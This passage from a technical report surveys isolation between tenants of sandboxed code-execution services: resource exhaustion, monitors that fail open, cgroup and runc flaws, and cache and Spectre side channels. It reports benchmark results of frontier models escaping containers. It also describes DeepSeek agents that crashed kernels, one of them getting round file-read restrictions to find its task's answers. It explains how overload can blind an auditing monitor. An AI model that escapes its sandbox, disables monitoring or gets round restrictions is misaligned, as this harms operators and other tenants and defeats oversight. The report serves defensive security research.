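The kernel also keeps many tables and counters with a maximum size. For example, it can limit how many files are open across the whole host, and starting a program or making a network connection adds to the same count. If one container pushes the count to its limit, a neighbour with plenty of memory and processor time may be unable to run even a simple command.

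Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021) call these abstract resources in *Demons in the Shared Kernel*, to distinguish them from physical ones such as memory. Version 1 of control groups, the usual choice at the time, had 13 controllers, and only one, the process limit, covered an abstract resource.

Linux gives each container its own set of process numbers, but every process also takes a number from a supply shared by the whole host. The process limit stops a container from using up this supply by endlessly copying its own processes. But a container can also cause the kernel to create kernel threads, which take numbers from the same supply without counting towards the container's limit.

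To find out how common such resources are, Yang and colleagues built a program that analysed the source code of Linux 5.10. It found 1,844 that a container could reach. They removed 342 that already had some limit or separation between containers or users, and 492 that could not be used up, such as simple on/off settings, which left 1,010. They then ran test programs and confirmed that 501 of these could be consumed repeatedly. Some of the 501 may not offer a way to stop a neighbour's work, because their maximums may be very high or running out of them may have little effect.

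Yang and colleagues chose seven resources whose effects they understood and tried to exhaust each one. They ran the tests on a laboratory machine and on servers from four cloud companies, with an attacking container and a victim container sharing a kernel. Neither container had special privileges, and both ran under the usual security restrictions.

| Shared resource | Effect on the neighbour when it runs out | Where the attack worked |
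|---|---|---|
| Process numbers | It cannot start programs | Laboratory, Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| Memory for delayed disk writes | Its disk speed falls by more than 90% | Laboratory, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba |
| File records on a disk (inodes) | It cannot create files | Laboratory, Alibaba |
| Open files | It cannot open files or start programs | All five |
| Terminal sessions | New remote logins fail | All five |
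| Tracked network connections | It loses packets at random | All five |
| Stored randomness for cryptography | Programs that need it have to wait | Laboratory, Microsoft, Alibaba |

Most of these attacks make operations fail outright, which can be worse for a tenant than a slowdown. In some of the cloud tests, the software that manages the containers removed the victim. The main exception is the disk attack, which cut the victim's write speed on the laboratory machine from 1.2 GB to 32.6 MB per second. The kernel had reached its host-wide maximum for data waiting in memory to be written, so every program had to wait for the disk itself.

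Yang and colleagues put both containers on one virtual server of their own, so these cloud results don't show that one customer could attack another. They note that public clouds usually keep different customers' containers in separate virtual machines. The companies confirmed the problem for containers that share a kernel. It would therefore apply to a code-execution service that places several tenants' containers on one kernel, and to rival teams under one account. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so using up a kernel table there should affect only the containers in the same virtual machine.

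gVisor was exposed to two of the seven attacks, on open files and on tracked network connections. The other five did not work. gVisor has its own kernel, but its helper process was opening real files on the host for the sandbox, and the sandbox's packets were passing through the host's network.

Some of these gaps have narrowed. Yang and colleagues report that Linux 5.10 removed the wait for stored randomness. Version 2 of control groups lets the kernel track each group's delayed disk writes and slow down a group that has too many, although the host-wide maximum still applies. Newer versions of systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, raise the host-wide limit on open files to its maximum. The memory for each open file counts towards the sandbox's memory limit, so on those systems the sandbox should reach its memory limit before the host reaches its file limit. These changes cover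 only particular resources, and Yang and colleagues argue that adding a limit for every abstract resource would slow the kernel too much.

A shared kernel can also crash, which stops every container that uses it. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that ran an ordinary text search over its whole filesystem. The search reached a special file containing information about the kernel's memory, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. In another incident, an agent that was supposed to send attack commands to a separate test machine ran them in its own container and crashed its own kernel. An agent can therefore bring down a shared kernel by accident without exhausting a table, and a resource cap would not have prevented either crash.

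### MicroVMs and userspace kernels pass work to the host

Giving every sandbox its own kernel removes many of these shared tables, but the host still has to do some of the work. When a program in a microVM saves a file, the guest kernel sends the data to a virtual disk, and a program on the host writes it to a real one. The host's kernel uses its own memory, tables and threads to complete that write.

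Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks are Forwarded*, studied this in Firecracker and in Kata Containers, an open-source system that runs containers inside microVMs. They ran a standard set of Linux tests in the sandbox and recorded which system calls the host programs made in response. They then searched the paths leading to those calls by hand for missing permission checks or rate limits. They developed eight attacks, six that exhausted resources and two that exploited mistakes in permissions.

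The disk attack used the same host-wide limit on delayed writes that had affected ordinary containers. On the laboratory machine, a single Kata sandbox cut a neighbour's disk speed by 93.4%, and Firecracker sandboxes cut it by 86.7%. A larger server from Alibaba, with 192 GB of memory, could hold more unwritten data, so the attack needed at least two Kata sandboxes. Two cut the neighbour's disk speed by 94.6%, and ten by 98.5%.

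In the network attack, ten sandboxes opened enough connections among themselves to fill the host's connection table. A neighbour then lost 55% of its packets with Kata and 60% with Firecracker on the laboratory machine, and connections to a web server in a neighbouring sandbox timed out. This amounts to a failure for a tenant whose agent needs to download a package or call an outside service.

Virtual machines also create new kinds of kernel work that isn't charged to the sandbox. The host needs kernel threads to emulate timers and, for Kata, to move network packets. As with ordinary containers, these threads belonged to the top-level control group. When two Kata sandboxes exchanged a lot of data, each used about as much uncharged processor time in these threads as it was charged for. Ten Firecracker sandboxes that triggered large amounts of timer work reduced a neighbour's processor performance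 by 75%.

Xiao and colleagues ran the cloud tests on whole physical servers that they rented, so the tests did not affect other customers. They had to build the systems themselves, and they changed the open-source software that manages Firecracker containers to activate some of its features. The percentages show what can happen when several tenants' microVMs share these components on one host. Amazon's own services may use different limits and settings, and the percentages may be too high or too low for any particular service.

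One of the eight attacks crashed the host through a permission mistake, not resource exhaustion. The management software had full control of the host and failed to check a file path, so an attacker could empty essential system files. The other permission mistake the study found was in virtiofs, which Kata uses to share files between the host and the sandbox. The virtiofs developers fixed it by removing an unnecessary privilege from the program that handles the files on the host, but the fix doesn't limit how much work a sandbox can pass to that program.

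More recent work suggests that hosts still don't fully account for the resources microVMs use. In *Enjoy the Free Lunch, Someone Paid for Us*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared what a guest physically used with what the host recorded. They found two ways to use memory and one way to use disk space that the host doesn't count properly. The memory gaps involve data that the system treats as part of a file, and the storage gap involves file locations that the host doesn't monitor.

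Wang and colleagues confirmed that their combined attack was feasible on microVM containers deployed in the Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba clouds. In their billing model, it reduced the attacker's bill to about 42% of the original with both Kata and Firecracker. It also cut neighbours' disk throughput by as much as 67%. A customer who only wants cheaper computing therefore has a reason to use the same gaps, and would slow the neighbours as a side effect.

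Language-level isolates have a related weakness. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) examines WebAssembly, a compact code format that a runtime can execute without giving each program its own operating system. Several of the most widely used runtimes did too little to isolate programs' resources. A program could exhaust the host's resources through the runtime's file functions and so damage the operating system or other programs.

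### Control groups do not measure memory traffic

A memory cap limits how much data a sandbox holds but not how often it reads that data. A program that holds 1 GB and reads all of it ten times a second moves 10 GB each second, although its control group records only 1 GB of use. The cores on a processor share a limited number of connections to memory, and when one program uses most of their capacity, other programs have to wait.

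A capped sandbox can also slow its neighbours through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Many cores usually share the cache's largest level. A program that works through a lot of data fills this level and pushes out what its neighbours had stored there. They must then fetch their data from main memory, which takes several times as long.

A processor cap doesn't solve this, and it can make things worse for the victim. The kernel counts time spent waiting for memory as processor time, so a slowed neighbour uses more of its quota to do the same work, and the kernel pauses it sooner. Limiting the attacker to one core reduces the memory traffic it can cause, but one core can still use a noticeable share of the total.

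Wang and colleagues report that their attack reduced neighbours' memory bandwidth, the rate at which they could move data to and from memory, by up to 57.1%. The attack also used uncharged memory and disk space, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of memory traffic alone when a sandbox's other resource use is fully charged.

The effect on a real program depends on how much of its time it spends waiting for memory. Suppose a program spends half its time waiting, and the waiting time is inversely proportional to bandwidth. If bandwidth falls by 57.1%, the waiting takes 2.33 times as long and the whole run takes about 67% longer. A program that normally needs 20 seconds would take about 33 and would fail under a 30-second timeout. A program that does long calculations on a small amount of data would hardly slow down.

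Some interference happens inside a single core, where simultaneous multithreading lets two programs run at the same time and compete for the core's internal parts. Huang and colleagues measured this by taking tasks that needed quick responses from a real evaluation and running them next to background work that used 10% to 50% of the host's capacity. The interference lengthened response times by 45.2%. Lowering the background work's priority is not enough, because priority decides which program gets a thread first but doesn't stop a different program from using the core's other thread.

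When they also used core scheduling to keep unrelated background work off the same core, the increase fell to 17.3%. Core scheduling doesn't separate the cache and memory connections that different cores share, so these may account for some of the remaining increase. The test measured the slowdown from ordinary background work, and a program designed to interfere as much as possible might cause more.

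Operators that rent out long-lived virtual machines can reserve particular cores for each customer, but this is harder for services that run many short programs. Hosts in such services are expected to be overcommitted, so different tenants compete for the same processor (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023, *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*). Even reserved cores normally share the largest cache and the connections to memory.

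Containers, gVisor and microVMs are all exposed, because sandboxes share the same hardware whichever kernel they use. The direct harm is slowdown, which becomes a failure if the run times out and can also mislead an agent that is timing its own code. A host crash is unlikely, because the hardware makes programs wait and doesn't run out as memory does. Some server processors can measure and restrict memory traffic, but control groups don't use this ability, so an operator has to set it up separately.

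### The service's own storage and control systems run out

A sandbox's cap covers little of the work the service does outside the sandbox, and one overloaded component can affect sandboxes on many hosts.

Captured output is a simple example. On DeepSeek's platform, a helper program records what each command prints so that users can collect it later. Huang and colleagues report that one agent ran a command that prints text without end, and the recorded output grew to tens of gigabytes, although the command needed very little memory. If the service keeps such output outside the sandbox's own disk, the sandbox's disk limit won't stop it, and a full disk could cause writes to fail for everyone who uses it. Huang and colleagues don't report such failures in other sandboxes.

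In another DeepSeek incident, an agent looking for the answers to its task tried to get around restrictions on reading protected files. It used an unusual operation that swaps the contents of two files, which damaged the filesystem's internal records and forced the filesystem to shut down. The agent wasn't trying to damage the system, but storage became unavailable, much as it does when space runs out.

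Software that manages containers can run out of processor time too. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, activity in a container caused extra work in Docker's processes and in kernel threads, and total processor use was about three times the container's limit. The crash reporter had a much larger effect, but the management software also starts, stops and monitors every other container on the host, so delays there affect all of them.

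Starting a sandbox often takes more resources than running it. Each sandbox needs an image, the set of files with its operating system, tools and code. During one week, DeepSeek's sandboxes used more than 130 TB of these files, far more than one host could store. Most images served only a few sandboxes in each job, so a host often couldn't reuse files it had already fetched.

Huang and colleagues started 8,192 sandbox containers together on ten hosts and compared two ways of supplying the images. When each host copied complete images before starting its containers, the job took more than 60 minutes and wrote more than 1,600 GB to disk on each host. When containers fetched only the parts they needed, it took about 35 minutes and wrote about 700 GB per host.

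A second test compared two ways of giving sandboxes the code and tools that each task needs. The whole job took 79 minutes when every sandbox unpacked a compressed archive, and 45 minutes when the sandboxes read a shared copy directly. Huang and colleagues say that unpacking archives during a burst can make sandboxes time out before they have started. On a busy host, unpacking also takes processor time and disk bandwidth from sandboxes that are already running.

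Both tests used DeepSeek's own jobs on a separate group of machines, so they measure the effect of a large legitimate burst. A hostile tenant could cause a similar burst by starting many sandboxes with different images. Each sandbox might stay well within its caps, and most of the load would come before its program ran. DeepSeek limits how many resources each project can use and how many sandboxes a user can run at once. Its hosts can also reject new sandboxes when they are full, but that doesn't help if the storage system they share is overloaded.

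## Can exhausting a resource break the isolation itself?

Researchers have repeatedly shown on real machines that a sandbox can slow its neighbours or stop them working by exhausting a shared resource. People often confuse this with two stronger claims. One is that exhaustion can make a protective component fail, such as a monitor that records what programs do. The other is that exhaustion can let code escape, which means gaining access outside its sandbox.

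Each claim needs its own evidence because the consequences differ so much. A slowed neighbour loses time, a disabled monitor may miss an attack, and an escape can expose other tenants' files. A 2023 study directly supports the claim about protective components. The claim about escape is based mainly on the plausible idea that overload makes some timing-dependent bugs easier to exploit. Neither the public record of flaws in sandbox engines nor a major benchmark of sandbox escapes tests that idea.

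### Failing closed and failing open

When a host runs out of memory, the kernel could kill a security monitor, although Linux lets operators exempt important processes.

If the kernel kills gVisor's Sentry process or the Firecracker process that runs a microVM, the sandbox stops too, along with any hostile code inside. But if the kernel kills a separate monitoring process, the sandboxes keep running and nothing records what they do.

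Engineers call these two outcomes failing closed and failing open. A component fails closed if it blocks activity when it can't do its job, and fails open if it lets the activity through. For example, a bank vault should fail closed in a power cut by staying locked, while a fire exit should fail open by unlocking.

Suppose a service checks every outgoing connection against a list of permitted domains, but the program doing the checking is too busy to respond in time. The service refuses the connection if the check fails closed, but allows it if the check fails open, even when the domain is one it would normally block.

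If the check fails closed, an attacker who can overload it can cut off network access for every tenant that depends on it. Accepting this denial of service to avoid losing protection is usually the right choice for a component that keeps tenants' data apart, but failing open makes more sense for one that only collects performance statistics.

Components also fail open by mistake, because programmers rarely test what happens when something runs out. In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that lists the main security risks in web applications, added a category for mishandled errors and unusual conditions. According to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, the draft category covers 24 types of weakness, including failing open.

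Poor error handling can also make exhaustion worse. Secure Code Warrior, a company that trains programmers in security, gives the example of an application that detects file upload errors during a denial-of-service attack but doesn't release the resources those uploads were using. Each failed upload then leaves fewer resources for later requests. The OWASP category covers web applications in general, so it doesn't show how often code-execution services have these faults.

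### Overload can disable a monitor

The direct evidence concerns auditing frameworks, which record system calls and other events so that an operator can detect an attack or reconstruct it later. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) describes a "super producer", a program that generates more events than the framework can handle. In its experiments and case studies, an attacker could use one to disable existing frameworks or paralyse the whole system.

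If an auditing framework can't keep up and discards the extra events, programs run normally but some of their actions go unrecorded, so the framework has failed open. If it instead makes programs wait until it has recorded everything, the record stays complete but the machine slows down. The study cites reports that Falco, a security monitor for containers, has dropped system-call events, which suggests that monitors lose events in ordinary use as well.

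The study also proposes NODROP, a framework that isolates the resources involved in auditing. NODROP prevented the attack while adding less overhead to applications than Sysdig, an existing monitoring tool. Its overhead was 6.30% lower on average across eight hardware configurations.

This is good evidence that overload can defeat a protective component, but it covers only one kind of component. It also applies less directly to microVMs than to containers. A monitor on the host can record a container's system calls, but system calls made inside a microVM go to its guest kernel, so a flood of them would mainly affect a monitor inside the guest.

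The sandbox still confines the program after a monitor is lost, so the loss isn't itself an escape. It matters most when the operator relies on the monitor to detect and stop escape attempts, because an attacker could then make many attempts without being caught.

### Overload may make timing-dependent bugs easier to exploit

A race condition is a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. For example, a program might check that a file is safe and then open it. If something replaces the file in between, the program opens a file it never checked.

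A busy machine can lengthen that gap, because the kernel may pause the program between the check and the opening. The attacker's own program may slow down as well, so whether more load helps the attacker depends on the bug.

Even a small increase in the chance of success could matter if the attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. If overload raised p to 0.1%, that chance would rise to about 63%. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and a real bug could behave quite differently.

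Race conditions can cause serious sandbox flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list three that the developers of runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other systems, disclosed together in November 2025. All three involve races in how runc sets up a container's files and could let code escape. At least three older runc flaws follow the same pattern. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't report whether a busy host makes any of these flaws easier to exploit, so their list isn't evidence that resource exhaustion contributes to such escapes.

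### The code that limits resources can have flaws too

Control groups are the main defence against exhaustion on Linux, but they are also kernel code that a sandbox may be able to attack. One example is the flaw CVE-2022-0492 (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed vulnerabilities). According to the security news site Security Affairs, Yiqi Sun and Kevin Wang discovered it, and the Linux developers announced it on 4 February 2022.

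The flaw is in version 1 of control groups. When the last process in a group ends, the kernel can start a clean-up program on the host. That program runs with full administrative rights, so only an administrator should be able to choose it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that Linux didn't check whether the process choosing the program had those rights. Under some circumstances, a program in a container could therefore run its own code on the host as an administrator.

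A very short patch added the missing check. The security company SentinelOne lists kernels up to 5.17-rc2, a test version of Linux 5.17, as affected. Aqua Security's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability* notes that the security restrictions in common container configurations block the attack, but still advises operators to install the patch quickly and restart their machines.

Old flaws can stay dangerous for years if operators don't patch them. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, CVE-2022-0492 is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. The catalogue entry set a deadline of 5 June 2026 for applying a fix or other protection, more than four years after the flaw was announced. It doesn't identify the victims, so it isn't evidence of attacks on code-execution services.

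This flaw shows that the code enforcing a cap can itself provide a way out of the sandbox. It doesn't support the claim that exhaustion leads to escape, because an attacker could use it without exhausting anything.

A runc flaw from 2024, CVE-2024-21626, also involved control groups. When runc started a container, it left open a connection to the host directory that holds control-group settings, and code in the container could use that connection to reach the host's files.

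### Two years of published flaws in sandbox engines

Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched public databases for vulnerabilities in five sandbox engines between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026. They found 11 and classified each by its main effect. Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun are microVM engines, like Firecracker.

| Engine | Escape | Leak of host information | Breach inside the sandbox only | Host denial of service | Total |
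|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| runc | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All five | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Some flaws in the escape column fall short of a complete escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov label one of the Firecracker flaws and the Cloud Hypervisor flaw as potential escapes, because each could corrupt memory on the host but nobody had published a full attack. They label one of the runc flaws as limited. They describe the seven flaws as involving memory errors, mishandled file paths and races, and don't attribute any to exhaustion.

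The classification puts none of the 11 in its categories for denial of service against the host or against other sandboxes. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that hosts resist exhaustion well.

Most importantly, exhaustion often involves no flaw in an engine. An overcommitted host can run out of memory while every program works as its developers intended, and nobody would normally register that as a vulnerability. Shared kernel tables and processor caches can also cause similar problems while working as designed. None of the 11 corresponds to the uncounted memory and disk space that Wang and colleagues used to slow neighbours in microVM containers.

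The count also leaves out the Linux kernel, which does much of the work that sandboxes compete for. The databases contain about 3,500 kernel vulnerabilities from the same two years, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered it infeasible to classify them one by one. Some of these may well allow denial of service.

Two years is a short period for judging engines with so few published flaws. Engines can have bugs of this kind. Before 2021, and so outside that period, Firecracker had a vulnerability that let a buffer for its virtual serial port keep growing and deny service to the host.

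A low count may also mean that few people have looked. The study therefore excludes libkrun from its ranking, having found no published vulnerabilities, public fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs) or academic studies of that engine. The study also assumes a single tenant, so it wasn't designed to test whether one customer can exhaust a host that others depend on.

### What SandboxEscapeBench tests

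A vulnerability record shows which flaws people have found, but not whether an AI agent could exploit them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tested this with SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The benchmark gives the model control of a container inside a virtual machine, which serves as the container's host. To succeed, the model must read a secret text from a file in the virtual machine but outside the container. If the model gets out of the container, the virtual machine still separates it from the computer running the test.

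There are 18 scenarios, each with a deliberate weakness. Four involve Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Eight involve a container's settings or the software that runs it, and six involve the kernel or how the container shares it. Some weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far too many privileges, and others are known flaws in old software. The model is instructed to escape but isn't told which weakness is present.

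A security expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by difficulty, and two others checked the ratings. A professional should need less than half an hour for a scenario at level 1 or 2, and one to two hours for one at level 5. Each model had five attempts at each scenario. The table shows the success rates of eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
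| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

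The first four models are from the original study, published in March 2026. Marchand and colleagues added the other four in an update after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every scenario at least once. Opus 4.5, released the previous November, had solved ten of the 18. (The paper isn't entirely consistent about Opus 4.5. Elsewhere it gives an overall rate of 49% and reports no success at level 5.)

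Some of the improvement probably comes from longer attempts. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original models' limit, and success generally rose with the number of tokens. A model can also score low because it stops early. GPT-5.2 did so in 92% of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 never did.

One of the level 3 scenarios uses CVE-2022-0492, the control-group flaw. None of the original models solved it, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview succeeded in all five attempts, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded in three. A model can therefore escape through a flaw in resource-control code if the operator hasn't patched it.

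Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that at launch every escape relied on a known misconfiguration or a published vulnerability, and that the tests found no new flaws. The results are therefore strong evidence about badly configured or unpatched containers. They can't show how often a model would escape from a well-maintained container, and they don't cover gVisor or microVMs.

They also provide little evidence about exhaustion. No scenario tests whether a model can escape by using up memory, processor time or a kernel table. Dirty COW, the only race condition among the known flaws, comes closer because it depends on timing. Only Mythos Preview solved that scenario, in three of five attempts, but Marchand and colleagues didn't vary the load on the machine. The benchmark also doesn't test whether overload can disable a monitor, because it assumes no active monitoring, logging or intrusion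 detection.

In the longer attempts, trying to escape sometimes caused a denial of service, rather than the other way around. Models crashed the sandbox while trying to exploit a weakness and then couldn't run any more commands. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts and in 47% to 65% of the failures of the other three newer models.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in a real service it would end the attempt and attract attention. In about a quarter of the crashes, however, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. On a host where many tenants' containers share a kernel, a failed escape like this could stop every tenant's work.

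## Can code in one sandbox learn another's data by timing the processor?

Side channels let a hostile program learn about other programs on the same machine without escaping its sandbox. It can sometimes infer a secret, such as a website's private key, by timing its own operations.

Researchers have used processor timing to learn data from other sandboxes on the production systems of Google and Cloudflare, using test targets they set up themselves. The fastest attacks took seconds once the attacker's code was on the same machine as the target, while others took hours or days. There appears to be no published attack of this kind on a commercial service for running AI-written code, but such services use the same kinds of processor and sandbox engine.

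### How a cache reveals what a program did

A processor keeps recently used program code and data in caches, which are small, fast memories. Each core has its own caches, and many cores share a larger one called the last-level cache. Data from the nearest cache arrives in about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), while data from main memory can take around a hundred times as long.

A program can tell whether its data is still in the processor's cache by timing its own reads. Suppose an attacker fills one part of a shared cache with its data. If reading that data later becomes slow, another program has probably used the same part of the cache and pushed the data out. This tells the attacker roughly where and when the other program accessed memory, but not what it read.

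That can be enough if the victim's behaviour depends on a secret, such as a cryptographic key, which is a long string of ones and zeros. A program might work through its key one digit at a time, running one piece of code for a one and a different piece for a zero. If the two pieces occupy different parts of the cache, an attacker who sees which part the program uses at each step can work out the key.

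Programmers can prevent this by making the code take the same steps whatever the key is, and developers of modern cryptographic libraries generally try to. Few people write ordinary programs that way. A script that analyses sales figures will use the cache differently for different data, but an attacker can learn much less about the figures from that pattern than about the key in the example above.

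### How speculative execution exposes data directly

Processors also save time by working ahead, which is called speculative execution. When a program reaches a decision, such as whether a requested record is within a permitted range, the information needed to decide may not have arrived yet. The processor predicts the outcome from earlier ones and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and the program continues as if the extra work had never happened.

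Speculative work leaves a trace in the cache. Suppose the processor speculatively reads a secret number between 0 and 255 and uses it to choose which of 256 memory locations to read next. It then discards the number, but the chosen location is now in the cache. An attacker who can tell which location has become faster to read knows the number.

Spectre attacks, first reported in 2018, work by influencing the processor's predictions. Related attacks exploit flaws that make a processor briefly supply data to a program before it finishes checking whether the program may have that data. One such flaw, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), exposes data in a core's nearest cache. Others, known as microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), expose data passing through small buffers inside a core.

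These attacks can be more serious than watching a cache because they can reveal the contents of memory. A password or an uploaded file may leak even if the program that handles it behaves the same way for all data.

### What an attacker needs

The attacker must first run code on the same hardware as the victim (co-location). An attack through the last-level cache only requires sharing a processor. Attacks on a core's buffers or predictions require sharing that core, either at the same time, through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), or by taking turns.

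With random placement, an attacker shares the victim's host only by chance, but can try many times. If a service places each sandbox at random on one of 160 hosts and an attacker starts 480 sandboxes, the chance that at least one lands on the victim's host is 1 − (1 − 1/160)⁴⁸⁰, or about 95%. The DeepSeek unit described earlier has 160 hosts. The attacker would also have to work out which sandbox was on the victim's host, and the victim would still have to be running. An attacker willing to steal from any tenant would need much less luck, because nearly every busy host has several tenants.

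The signal must also be clear enough to measure. Other tenants add noise by using the same caches, and the attacker needs a precise clock. Programs in containers and microVMs can usually read one directly, but some services based on language-level isolates deliberately provide only a coarse clock.

An attack can take much longer than its leak rate suggests. At one byte per second, reading a 256-byte key would take just over four minutes. An attack on Google's cloud that leaked data at about this rate took 14 hours on average, mostly because the attacker first had to search a very large memory for the key.

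Finally, the victim must have a secret that is worth the effort. Researchers often target cryptographic keys, which are short, valuable and easy to check. In a code-execution service, the most valuable short secret may be an access token that lets an agent use an outside service. A large spreadsheet would take much longer to read, and a few scattered bytes of it might be useless.

### Firecracker relies on the processor and kernel for protection

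Amazon listed information disclosure and covert channels among the dangers Lambda's sandboxes must protect against. Weissman and colleagues tested how much of that protection comes from Firecracker itself. They ran existing demonstration attacks directly on a server and then in microVMs, using Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0, the latest version in July 2023. The server had an Intel Skylake 4114 processor and ran Linux 5.10. Both Firecracker versions gave the same results.

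| Attack family | What it exploits | Result with Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Medusa, a type of MDS | A buffer that combines writes to memory | Disabling SMT alone stopped only one of the working variants |
| RIDL and related MDS attacks | Other small buffers in a core | Disabling SMT alone stopped five of the seven attacks that could run in a microVM |
| Spectre-PHT | Predictions of whether a program will take a branch | Leaked between microVMs, even when they took turns on one thread |
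| Spectre-BTB | Predictions of where a program will jump | Leaked between microVMs sharing a core through SMT, but not when they took turns |
| Spectre-RSB | Predictions of where a function will return | No leak |
| Spectre-STL | Predictions of whether a read depends on an earlier write | Leaked only within a single process |

One Medusa variant worked between microVMs but not between ordinary processes on the same server. Weissman and colleagues think this is probably because virtual machines use an extra layer of memory addresses. Disabling SMT didn't stop the attack, but a Linux setting that clears the core's buffers when the processor switches to untrusted code did. The operator had to enable the setting in the host's kernel, because enabling it inside the microVM had no effect. Amazon's recommendations for Firecracker hosts at the time didn't mention this setting, although most Linux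 distributions enable it by default.

Spectre-PHT leaked data even with all of Amazon's recommended protections on. Those include disabling SMT, which Weissman and colleagues simulated by making the two microVMs take turns on one thread. One form of the attack worked only in that arrangement, not when the microVMs ran at the same time on two threads of a core. Linux's standard protection covers the kernel but doesn't stop one tenant's program from influencing branch predictions in another's.

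These tests show that the processor can leak data across the boundary between microVMs. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could steal something from a real customer. The victims were demonstration programs containing code suitable for the attack. A real victim may have no such code or may not let a stranger influence its inputs. In the Spectre tests between microVMs, Weissman and colleagues also turned off the random arrangement of memory addresses, which made the attacker's code easier to match to the victim's. They kept older processor firmware because an update would have disabled a feature that some of the MDS attacks need.

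Amazon's security team replied that additional measures protect its own services from these attacks. It agreed that Firecracker alone doesn't protect against them and planned to update its recommendations. The reply is reassuring for Lambda, but a smaller company that runs Firecracker on its own hosts doesn't get those additional measures with the software.

Some of the leaks have known fixes. The buffer-clearing setting stops the Medusa variant that is specific to microVMs. The Spectre-BTB leak probably came from a Linux bug that switched off one protection when another was active. Google reported the bug in Linux 6.2, and Weissman and colleagues found the same code in their 5.10 kernel. Fixing it should prevent the leak. Spectre-PHT has no general fix; programmers can insert instructions that stop the processor from working ahead at risky points, but using them everywhere would slow programs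 severely.

### Noise did not protect Google Cloud Run

Cloud providers have doubted that cache attacks work outside a laboratory. In its description of EC2's security design, Amazon dismisses attacks through the last-level cache as impractical. The argument is that real hosts are noisy and that an attacker can't count on sharing a host with the victim, or on sharing it for long.

*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' containers on demand. Background activity touched each part of the cache an average of 11.5 times per millisecond, about 40 times as often as on a quiet laboratory machine. The best existing method of preparing to watch one part of the cache succeeded 98.8% of the time in the laboratory and 56% of the time on Cloud Run. Preparing to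 watch the whole cache would have taken more than 14 hours, but Cloud Run ends a request after an hour at most.

Waiting for a quiet time of day didn't help. Conditions between 3 and 5 a.m. were almost the same as during the day, possibly because the provider moves work onto fewer hosts when demand falls. Packing work densely may therefore make cache attacks harder by keeping hosts noisy, though it also puts more potential victims on the same host as the attacker.

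Zhao and colleagues then developed faster methods, which cut the preparation time for the whole cache to 2.4 minutes. To find the right part of the cache, they looked for activity that repeated at the frequency they expected from the victim. Background noise has no such pattern, so it was much easier to filter out.

The victim was a container that produced digital signatures. Each signature uses a new 571-bit secret number, and an attacker who learns enough bits from several signatures can calculate the permanent private key. The attack recovered a median of 81% of the bits, in about 19 seconds on average once the attacker's container was on the victim's host.

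The demonstration depended on conditions that helped the attacker. The victim used a deprecated version of the OpenSSL cryptographic library with a known weakness that makes the sequence of instructions it runs depend on the secret. The attacker also knew how the library was arranged in memory and could trigger new signatures by sending requests. When the attacker knew roughly where to look, the search for the right part of the cache succeeded in 94.1% of attempts and took 6.1 seconds on average. Without that knowledge, it succeeded in 73.9% of attempts and took three minutes on average.

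The 19 seconds don't include the time it takes to reach the victim's host. The same research group had already developed techniques for reaching a victim's host on Cloud Run, and reports that the techniques can reach a large share of a victim's containers when those are spread over several hosts. Random placement therefore isn't a dependable barrier on Cloud Run, although other services may place their sandboxes differently.

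*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the work, describes it as the first demonstration of information leaking between tenants on Cloud Run. The attack refutes the general claim that noise makes such attacks impractical. It also shows that keeping tenants on separate cores isn't enough, because it worked across cores through their shared cache. But it doesn't show that an attacker could do the same to up-to-date cryptographic software.

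### An old Intel flaw exposed a key on Google's cloud

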